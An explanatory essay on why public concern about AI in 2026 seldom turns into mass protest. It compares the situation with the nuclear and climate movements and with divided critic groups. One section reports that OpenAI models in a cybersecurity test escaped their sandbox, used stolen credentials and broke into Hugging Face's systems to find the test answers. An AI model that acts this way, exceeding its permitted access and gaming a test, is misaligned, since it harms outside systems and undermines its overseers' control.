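The 1963 test ban came after nine years of protest about fallout. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 also contributed, because it had frightened the American and Soviet governments. But the treaty addressed fallout without limiting the arms race, as one would expect if the leaders were responding to public alarm.

Climate institutions came before the mass movement. Governments had created the IPCC and signed the UN climate convention by 1992, sixteen years before 350.org was founded and twenty-six before the school strikes began. The strikers took their 2030 deadline from an IPCC report, and they could accuse governments of breaking promises made in Paris.

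As with climate change, official action on AI has so far come before mass protest. Testing institutes, a scientific panel and a draft law to ban superintelligence all existed before any AI protest drew much more than 1,000 people, so a lack of official attention cannot explain why the campaign is small. Official attention might even keep it small, if the declarations reassure people as the 1963 treaty did. The declarations could instead give campaigners something to hold governments to, beginning with the framework Guterres wants by November 2027.

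## Why does worry about AI seldom become protest?

Polls in the autumn of 2026 show that Americans are uneasy about AI and want it to develop more slowly. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a survey by the AP-NORC Center, which is run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) ran the same story with a photograph of a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall.

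Many Americans also worry that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 38% were very concerned about this and 35% were somewhat concerned (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The very concerned alone number about 100 million adults. If the walkout of 20 October drew about 1,200 people, as its one counted rally suggests, about one in 80,000 of the very concerned took part. In September 1981, 70% of Americans, or nearly 120 million adults, thought nuclear war was a real possibility. Up to a million people marched in New York the following June, or as many as one for every 120 worried adults. The two poll questions differ and the walkout figure is a guess, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

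### How many people want a halt?

Part of the answer is the wording of the polls. A person can be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival while thinking it very unlikely. Quinnipiac's sampling is sound, though, because it calls random phone numbers, whereas anyone can sign up to the opt-in panels that many pollsters use (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Opt-in results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel.

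Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternatives people are offered. In September the progressive firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. Common Dreams reported that 68% of respondents supported it and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

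Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Only 30% chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% preferred that companies slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In June the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative it offered (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

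The 30% is probably the best measure of support for a halt, because those people chose a halt over a milder option. That is still about 80 million adults, so a shortage of sympathisers cannot explain why protests draw crowds of two dozen.

### What voters put first

Salience, or how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, explains more about why worry seldom becomes protest. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. The share who thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two was 25% of all voters.

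Only about 2% of voters, therefore, both expected AI to end humanity and ranked it highly as a priority. That is roughly one in fourteen of the 27% who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Both ratios are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have had almost no effect on whether a voter treated AI as a priority.

| What people said | Share | Source |
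|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Support a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% | Common Dreams, September 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast | 64% | Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026 |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated, one of four options | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
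| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% | Jain, May–June 2026 |
| AI is one of the top two issues | 6% | Jain, May–June 2026 |

The campaign against nuclear weapons once had much wider public concern behind it than the campaign to halt AI does. In 1959, before the antinuclear movement collapsed, 64% of Americans named war as the most urgent problem. The survey question on AI let people give two answers, which made it easier for AI to be named, yet the share who named it was a tenth of war's share at its peak.

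Jain's 6% dates from before the September alarm, and AI may have risen among voters' priorities since, but it did not reach the top. Just before the midterm elections of 3 November, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in Gallup's polling. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). People who cannot afford groceries have a reason to put off worrying about superintelligence, even if they think it might kill them.

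Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. AI protests grew from two people to several hundred over those three years, so a general rise in concern does not explain their growth.

### No Hiroshima

The most familiar explanation is that AI has not yet had a visible disaster. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, made this argument in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence. The group says movements often form around a trigger event, a shock that quickly brings in new people, such as the Chernobyl nuclear accident or the murder of George Floyd. These events mostly amplify movements that already exist. For AI, the group suggested that the trigger could be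 an autonomous weapon going badly wrong or sudden mass unemployment.

Jain compares opinion on AI with opinion on abortion. Polls showed that Americans did not want the Supreme Court to overturn Roe v. Wade, but they did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans until the court made it. Jain thinks opinion on AI could move as suddenly once people feel the effects in their own lives. There is a hint of this in The Argument's poll, where voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

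The early 1980s are the best counterexample to the idea that mass protest needs a disaster. Fear of nuclear war grew without a new nuclear attack, because officials talked about fighting such a war and governments deployed new missiles. The freeze campaign could draw on images of Hiroshima, but so could campaigners in 1970, when hardly anyone was marching against nuclear weapons. The sense that nuclear war had become more likely was enough to make people protest.

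AI had two such changes in 2026, and neither produced a large crowd.

### The break-out of July 2026

In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment by using a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet. To look for the test answers, they then used stolen credentials and other exploits to break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in by itself, days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

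People who work on AI took the breach very seriously. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, one of the AI company employees who signed that month's letter on pacing development, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

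Legislators reacted too. On 4 September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called such behaviour a "warning shot" in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, and argued that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. In Congress, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu promoted bills to address the break-outs. One would require developers of the most advanced models to report security breaches and dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department within seven days, and the department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious cases.

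Less than two months after the break-out by OpenAI's models, only about two dozen people came to the Stop the AI Race rally in San Francisco. The victims may explain why the break-out led to less protest than nuclear testing did. The Bravo nuclear test of 1954 sickened fishermen and put radioactive material into food that anyone might eat. The OpenAI models stole the answers to an exam from a technology company that had already dealt with the problem. An engineer can see that a machine pursued its goal through other people's computers without permission. To most other people it was one more hacking story, and nobody they knew had lost anything.

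### The resignation of September 2026

The second shock was a warning that Jacob Coxon posted on 8 September, when he announced his resignation from Anthropic. The post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Researchers had discussed such odds for years, but millions of people now heard them for the first time. Axios compared the effect to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

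PauseAI UK gained tens of thousands of new sign-ups, fewer than one for every thousand views of the post. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the campaign because the views came from all over the world and one person could account for several. Still, most people who saw the post clearly took no further action with the group.

The losses at the next step were just as large. The rally of two dozen took place nine days after the post. PauseAI's November rally drew perhaps 1,000 people, only about 300 more than the British organiser's earlier growth rate implied. The surge may therefore have added fewer than one marcher for every hundred people who signed up.

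How opinion changed in September is less clear. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as the 55% in March. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a clear increase in concern, based on a poll of 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". Perhaps the debate made the extreme risks more vivid without changing what people expected from AI at work or at school.

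Support for a halt did not depend on Coxon. Data for Progress published its finding of 68% support the day after he resigned, so it must have done most or all of its interviews before his post spread. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office had announced the bill on 3 September. The public already held the opinion campaigners wanted, and the post gave people a reason to think about it for a week or two.

So the events of September count against the idea that campaigners only need attention. They give little evidence of what a real disaster would do, because nobody was hurt. Three months is also a short time, and some of September's new recruits may still turn up. Britain's first Aldermaston march came four years after the Bravo test.

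### A harm that is hard to picture

People can fear a danger they can imagine, even if no disaster has happened. Everyone knows roughly what a nuclear explosion looks like. The danger from AI involves a machine more intelligent than any person, pursuing goals nobody intended by means nobody can specify in advance. Social Change Lab's article calls such a future "just too hard, literally and emotionally, to imagine".

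Polls give this some support. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war and 34% chose climate change. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. People know what a malicious person is like but have much less idea what a malicious program would do.

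Yet a vivid fear does not guarantee protest. Nuclear war led the YouGov poll, with more than half the respondents counting it among the most likely ways for humanity to end, but nobody has organised anything like the 1982 march in recent years.

Climate change is a stronger counterexample. For decades, people could not see the gases or feel the change in average temperatures, and the worst effects were expected after most voters had died. Yet millions of people joined climate protests in 2019. Campaigners had made the danger concrete, partly by citing a 2030 deadline and pointing to the children who would have to live with the result, and floods and fires had helped. An abstract danger can therefore produce a mass movement, but this one took thirty years from James Hansen's Senate testimony, and campaigners may not have that long with AI.

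### Which messages move people?

If people seldom protest because they cannot picture the harm, better messages might help. In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain different news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more worried about the present harms, whichever headlines they had read.

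This finding answers a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from everyday problems. But the experiments measured concern, and people who report more concern may still not join a protest, so the results don't show campaigners how to increase turnout.

An experiment on climate messages, published in *Science Advances* in 2024, did measure effort. Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer in time and place strengthened belief in it by 2.3%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policies by 2.6%. A message designed to provoke negative emotions increased online sharing of information the most, by 12.1%.

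The researchers also gave participants a tedious on-screen task and paid for real trees to be planted if they completed it. None of the eleven interventions made people do more of this work, and several made them do less. Much the same seems to have happened on a larger scale in September 2026, when an alarming message spread very widely but few people then did anything that took effort. However, climate and AI are different subjects, and an online experiment lasting a few minutes cannot reproduce the effect of a friend asking someone to come to a march.

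### Tools that people like

A third explanation is that people enjoy using AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about one in four Americans use chatbots daily, and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* puts daily use of AI at 27%. Social Change Lab thought in 2025 that people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it". People who get help from a chatbot may find it odd to protest against the company that made it.

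Heavy use and heavy worry go together, which counts against this explanation. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Wealth may cause both, so the pattern does not prove that using AI makes people afraid of it, but it does show that familiarity with AI has not reassured them. Fewer than one in ten Americans in the Rutgers survey would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring or parole without human supervision.

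Using something has not stopped people from protesting against it. Almost all climate marchers used fossil fuels. AI users have even less to give up than climate marchers, because most proposals to halt AI would let them keep today's chatbots.

The benefits people expect from AI probably lead them to want a slowdown rather than a halt. CBS News found that Americans were optimistic about the scientific advances AI might bring but worried about jobs. A patient waiting for a treatment has good reason to want AI research to continue under supervision, but that demand makes a weaker slogan than "stop".

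Outside the United States, there may be less worry about AI to turn into protest. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones.

### "We can't pause"

People who want a halt may still think they cannot get one, and officials have encouraged that belief. On the day Coxon resigned, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

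Much of the public is pessimistic about how AI will be developed and regulated. Around half of respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll expected companies to develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards". A CBS News poll found that two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a figure that had hardly changed since 2023. Voters also cannot easily turn to the other party, because few respondents to the AP-NORC survey thought either party was better at handling AI.

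These polls measure distrust of government, which is not quite the same as believing that protest is useless. Distrust can lead people to protest, while a person who expects the government to act well without prompting has no reason to march. The nuclear freeze campaign grew while its supporters thought Reagan was leading them towards a war. They too heard that the other side would never stop, and Forsberg dealt with that objection by asking both superpowers to halt together.

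A more revealing survey would ask worried people whether they think a large protest could change what AI companies do. Those who said no would be the people who stay home because they think protest is futile. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", which suggests that many people have not given up on action.

### One more marcher

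A person who is frightened of AI, wants a halt and thinks a big enough campaign could win it may still stay at home, because the campaign would succeed or fail whether or not she joined. If a campaign wins something that benefits everyone, those who did nothing enjoy it as much as those who worked for it. The economist Mancur Olson described this free-rider problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* in 1965.

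A made-up example shows how little one person can gain by marching. Suppose a halt needs a million marchers and would cut her risk of dying by ten percentage points. If each marcher contributes equally, her share of the reduction is one ten-millionth. If she values her life at $10 million, marching is worth $1 to her, which is less than the bus fare.

If she also cares about the roughly eight billion other people the march helps to protect, her small contribution is worth billions of dollars by the same arithmetic. Free riding therefore explains why selfish people stay at home better than it explains why parents and others who also fear for other people do.

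There is good evidence that expecting a larger turnout can make people less likely to protest. Before a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked university students how many others they expected to attend, then told some of them how many of their fellow students actually planned to go. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to attend, and those who learned that it would be lower became more likely, as though other people's protest could replace their own.

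That result makes the small AI crowds more puzzling. If people stay away because others will do the work, a rally of two dozen people should attract them, since one more person would make a visible difference. But the Hong Kong students were deciding whether to join a well-known annual march. A tiny rally may look to a newcomer like a cause that has already failed, and joining it is embarrassing.

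Free riding was also a problem for the nuclear and climate campaigns, so by Boyer's test it cannot explain why their protests were so much larger. The campaigns differed in how they overcame it. Olson thought groups needed to offer members something outsiders could not get, and for many people that can be company. A churchgoer who supported the nuclear freeze did so among friends who would notice if she stayed away, and in Vermont a supporter only had to raise a hand at a town meeting. A pupil who joined the 2019 climate strikes got a day out of school with her classmates. To protest, someone who joined PauseAI's mailing list in September 2026 more often had to give up a day, travel to a city and stand with strangers.

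## Why have AI's critics not formed one campaign?

Some nurses who worry about AI belong to unions that are fighting over how hospitals use it. Other people are trying to keep data centres out of their towns, and others work on safety at AI companies. If they all campaigned together, they would draw far bigger crowds than PauseAI does. But many of those who feared AI most thought public protest would do more harm than good, and many of those willing to protest want something other than a halt.

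### Working from the inside

For about a decade, people who feared advanced AI mostly tried to persuade those building or regulating it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Their grants produced a steady supply of recruits for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government.

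This inside strategy made sense for a technical subject that few voters had heard of. An expert in a government office can draft a testing requirement instead of marching to ask for one. A researcher at an AI company may be able to delay a dangerous release, but only if her colleagues trust her, and they probably wouldn't if she picketed the building. Many advocates also feared that a public campaign would make AI a partisan issue, as climate change became in the United States. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that she found this fear more reasonable than the contempt some experts showed for the public. Temperament was also a factor. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

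Insiders also had some success beyond the American executive order and the European rules. Britain's AI Security Institute hired researchers from leading companies and became a model for institutes elsewhere. Within the companies, safety staff obtained significant computing power for alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. But President Trump was able to rescind the executive order with just a signature. Critics also accuse companies of "safetywashing", or pointing to their safety staff to look responsible while building ever more powerful models.

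Insiders had spent years trying to get executives to take the danger more seriously, and in September 2026 they could claim a larger success. Within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the pace of improvement in AI models must slow, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. Irreplaceable reprinted both remarks to promote its October walkout. But the insiders' strategy has so far changed executives' statements more than their actions, since neither company has stopped building stronger models.

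### Katja Grace asks why nobody wants to slow down

The inside strategy was compatible with slowing AI down, but for years its followers hardly discussed the idea. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, asked why in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), published three months before the pause letter. She observed that people around her had spent some fifteen years trying to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence, yet thought it unrealistic to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. She thought they were holding the two projects to different standards of ambition.

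Grace's colleagues had given her many reasons not to try to slow AI down. A slowdown might hand the lead to less careful developers, and a worldwide agreement seemed hopeless. AI researchers were also friends whose goodwill was useful, and the safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicted that a push for regulation would make them see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace suspected other motives that people were less ready to defend. Some hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to save their lives, some loved the intellectual problem, and some associated "slowing down AI" with terrorism.

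She rejected the idea that asking for caution betrays AI researchers. In surveys, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5% to 10%, so presumably many researchers wanted caution too. Other people could also ask for a slowdown if safety researchers could not do so without losing friends.

To test the fear of losing a race, she described a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI, which costs one unit. If either builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both lose ten units. If there is no catastrophe and only one has built, the builder takes ten units from the other. The average result for one player is:

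| | Other player builds | Other player does not build |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You do not build | −10 | 0 |

A player who builds alone loses one unit and then has equal chances of gaining ten and losing ten, so the average result is −1. Doing nothing is better if the other player also does nothing, but building is better if the other player builds. The same is true whenever the chance of catastrophe is between 45% and 90%. With these payoffs, building is always better below 45% and never better above 90%.

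Grace made up the payoffs, and she acknowledges that the harm from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. The game shows that "someone else will build it" is not always a good reason to build AI first, because the better choice depends on how dangerous the players think AI is and what they expect each other to do. It does not show that a halt is possible.

Her account of her colleagues is anecdotal, and she says people elsewhere in the field may have had different conversations. Some evidence suggests that the reluctance continued after the silence ended. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a march on Washington named after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The writer knew that more people than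 that worked in AI safety.

### Would a mass movement help?

Social Change Lab's *AI is on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) described a small response from civil society, mostly in rich countries, that was divided between people concerned with present harms and people concerned with extinction. It called for more coordination and more money for public campaigning. Rogers told Transformer that the climate movement can contain groups with very different tactics because they all want less warming. AI's critics have no such shared goal. She suggested that they meet regularly to look for one.

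Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued against trying to build a movement in his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He pointed out that nobody yet knows which laws would make AI safe, and that the best answer changes with the technology. A few experts can quietly drop an outdated proposal, but people who have marched for it may see any change as a betrayal. He thought a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a training limit of 10^25 operations, would by then have been making an unworkable demand. PauseAI's proposal includes both thresholds.

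Leicht also thought that an AI safety movement would struggle to tell whether it was winning. Road safety campaigners can use the number of deaths to decide when to move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can measure reductions in the risk of extinction. He therefore expected the movement to drift towards grievances that people feel more directly, such as lost jobs or dislike of big technology companies.

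Leicht's third worry was that organisers would discredit existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht thought they did so because public opposition looked genuine, and that the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed this opposition if AI safety donors had organised it. Two months after his essay, as he had feared, David Sacks was blaming distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Leicht preferred narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as the youth organisation Encode, which has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

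Leicht's argument about changing demands is less convincing. A ban on superintelligence targets the outcome people fear, so it does not go out of date when a new model appears. Leicht wrote that AI safety had no goal as ambitious as Britain's exit from the European Union, but the Future of Life Institute proposed such a ban the following month.

Organisers have answered such objections. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that his group welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support its solution, which should limit the drift Leicht expects. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK thinks the danger of populist activism is probably the best argument against his organisation, but he considers the present course riskier. He cites the abolitionists, the suffragettes and the civil rights movement as counterexamples to movements that did harm. More broadly, *From Catastrophic to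 Concrete* (2025), a paper on communicating AI risk, cites research finding that public campaigns on civil rights, climate and guns put their issues on the political agenda.

Elmore, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, is much angrier. She had been a leader in effective altruism for a decade before she began campaigning for a pause. She complains that effective altruists refused to come to her protests, then cited the small crowds as a reason to dismiss a pause. If she is right, supporters of the inside strategy helped to keep the protests small and then treated their size as evidence for that strategy. She also argues that the campaign can succeed without winning a full international pause, because growing demand for one makes milder measures easier to pass.

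Elmore's group, PauseAI US, had three staff and a projected annual budget of $440,000, less than 0.1 per cent of what AI safety funders gave in 2025. Elmore believes that the field's largest funder declined to explore a pause in 2023 because of its ties to Anthropic, but she gives no evidence of that motive. Readers replied that people could reasonably disagree about how the public would receive a pause campaign and how much safety work is possible inside the companies. One asked for figures on what her advocacy had cost and achieved, which is a fair request to make of the insiders too. But PauseAI US had done well in the forum's donation vote the year before, so many ordinary members seem to have been more sympathetic than the big donors.

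In a post written before the September surge in sign-ups, PauseAI argued that campaigners must be ready "before the window opens" to turn a sudden opportunity into political change. When tens of thousands of people signed up, the mostly volunteer organisation had to find something for them to do. More staff might have brought more of them to a rally, though some probably never intended to go.

### Different grievances

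Most people who are angry about AI came to the subject for reasons other than fear of superintelligence. In 2023 Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike, partly to demand safeguards against AI-generated scripts and digital copies of performers. Waging Nonviolence reports that studios had openly discussed scanning actors to reuse their likenesses permanently.

Many parents fear what chatbots do to children. Alliance for Better Future, a group of parents, technologists and conservatives, announced its launch in *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026). The announcement included a video in which parents told Congress that chatbots had hurt their children and even coached them to suicide. As the title suggests, the group does not oppose AI in general. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Littlejohn, one of its founders, objects to a debate in which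 everyone must be for or against innovation.

Researchers who study AI's effects on society often object most to the power it gives a few companies. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that the industry's plans would disenfranchise much of the public whether or not the technology works well, and adds that it often doesn't. Someone who thinks AI often fails has little reason to expect it to take over the world. Amba Kak, the institute's co-executive director, says in its *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* that campaigners must show how AI affects people's "material lives".

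A halt to frontier AI would do little for many of AI's critics. Most proposals would leave existing models running, and these models can already write scripts and give children terrible advice.

| Critics | Main grievance | Would a halt to stronger models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writers and actors | AI-generated scripts and digital replicas | Mostly not, since existing tools can make them |
| Parents | Chatbots that harm children | Not without changes to existing chatbots |
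| AI Now Institute | The power of a few companies | Partly, though today's leaders might keep their lead |
| Opponents of data centres | Bills, water and pollution | Partly, if companies needed fewer new buildings |
| PauseAI | Loss of control and extinction | Yes, if it held everywhere |

Campaigners for a halt could try to persuade AI's other critics to fear extinction, but that fear seems to move people less than other grievances do. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, who read about various harms from AI and then said how willing they were to act. Human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. Stated willingness is weaker evidence than attendance, but the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, also found that the public ranked existential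 risk lowest among concerns about AI.

Extinction is the campaign's strongest argument for a halt but a poor way to recruit supporters, while job losses recruit people who may be satisfied with better contracts. The Future of Life Institute, which has warned about extinction for years, now puts jobs first in its public appeal. *Take action* tells readers that AI companies "want to replace you" before it mentions bioweapons or extinction.

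### A movement against AI or against its buildings?

The largest group of active opponents is fighting data centres, the warehouses of chips that train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in 10 states that would restrict their construction. Political Wire reported that opponents won almost all of them. According to Capital B, a news site that covers Black communities, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

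The opponents' stated objections support calling this a movement against buildings. Capital B reported that they cite utility bills, water use and air pollution, and people might raise the same objections to a chemical plant. A town can vote against a data centre while its residents go on using chatbots that run somewhere else. If the developer builds in the next county instead, AI development has hardly slowed, even though the town got what it wanted. ZNetwork describes the resistance as largely organic, with no party or national organisation in charge, and says nimbyism has been very useful to it.

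The case for calling opposition to data centres a movement against AI is that many people object to both. The same article reports a growing sense among opponents that AI threatens humanity, and notes that students have booed graduation speakers for mentioning AI. The London march of 5 December also included a coachload of data centre opponents from north Devon. Opponents' motives matter less if enough towns refuse data centres, because developers cannot train larger models without somewhere to put the chips. Politicians have begun to combine the issues too. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* includes a summary of Senator Sanders's bill for a moratorium on data centres, which would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws on existential risk, workers and the environment.

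A survey could ask opponents whether they would accept a data centre that generated its own clean power, used little water and lowered everyone's bills. Those who still said no would be objecting to AI. Without such a survey, the evidence favours the narrower reading that opponents object to local construction, because voters decided about building near their homes, not about frontier models. The writer in ZNetwork only hopes that the fight will grow into "a larger struggle against A.I. advancements".

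The nuclear freeze campaign also grew through local ballots, but its voters endorsed one national demand. Freeze voters could not block a missile, whereas voters on data centres can block a building. However, 40 such victories do not establish a shared position on superintelligence.

Some safety advocates don't want to ally with broader anti-AI groups. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety in 2021, told Transformer that such an alliance would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstood the situation, and gave arguments over data centres' water use as an example. He may be right about the water, but local opponents of data centres who have spent a year attending council meetings are unlikely to join a campaign that begins by correcting them.

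### Attempts to unite them

Irreplaceable, whose founders include climate activists, has tried hardest to bring the grievances together. It named eighteen partners for the October walkout. At least three work mainly on AI: Stop the AI Race, Evitable and Humans in Control. Most of the others, such as Women's March, Food & Water Watch and Gen-Z for Change, are progressive groups with other causes. Humans in Control says it ultimately wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control, so at least one partner wants much more than local rules.

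Irreplaceable demands "a say", which would let the public decide how and where AI is used; "a stake", which would spread its economic benefits; and "a slowdown", which would prevent the development of AI that poses an existential risk. Someone who fears unemployment and someone who fears extinction can both support all three, but they may disagree about which to give up in a negotiation. The walkout's organisers refused to sacrifice "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives", listing careers first and lives last, as Leicht might expect.

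The timetable in Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* is slow for a group whose slogan is "Freeze AI Now". The group planned to recruit in 2026 and assemble a coalition with a shared federal agenda in 2027. It would press candidates in the 2028 elections, then push a new president and Congress to act within a hundred days in 2029. It wants binding rules by 1 January 2030. This schedule is sensible for passing an American law, but it runs past the three years within which Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover a "coin flip".

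The Future of Life Institute has a broader alliance but asks less of its members. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told the Inquirer that no other issue had Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders fighting for the same thing. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the institute, PauseAI, ControlAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. One of the institute's co-founders also helped start the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than fifty member organisations. The coalition works on policy, messaging and the design of safer AI systems, but its published list of work does not include a halt.

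It is much easier for left and right to sign a declaration together than to run a campaign, and they have mostly built separate organisations. Littlejohn and his colleagues wanted a distinctly conservative group, while Irreplaceable collects donations through ActBlue, the platform that Democratic candidates use. Constantin (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance* that tech workers and unions have their own political committee, which has $5 million, while its opponents have more than $100 million.

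Separate groups may suit this cause. A Republican senator is more likely to listen to conservative parents than to the Women's March, and the parents might leave a coalition that also campaigned on climate and immigration. But politicians can satisfy one group at a time, for instance by passing a law on children's chatbots and leaving frontier development alone. On 28 September, Common Dreams' *Wanted* (2026) was still calling for an organised political movement against the "AI oligarchs", three weeks after Coxon's warning had reached millions of people.

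Many of these groups share a distrust of the companies. When AI executives began talking about a pause in September, the digital rights group Fight for the Future published a statement titled *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Some critics had dismissed talk of extinction because it came from people selling the product. They could adopt the position in the statement's title and accept the warning without trusting the executives.

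### The radical flank

A campaign with many groups also has to decide what to do about its most disruptive members. In November 2025, OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown over an activist's alleged threat. Transformer reported at the time that he was said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. In April 2026, someone attacked Sam Altman's home. Transformer reported that the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

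The groups disagree about whether to break the law when doing so harms nobody. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal, while Stop AI's members have accepted arrest for blocking OpenAI's entrance. Elmore says she removed Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law and stage disruptive stunts. Michaël Trazzi chose a hunger strike, which is legal, because he thought a company would notice protesters only if they came back every day and were "actually being annoying".

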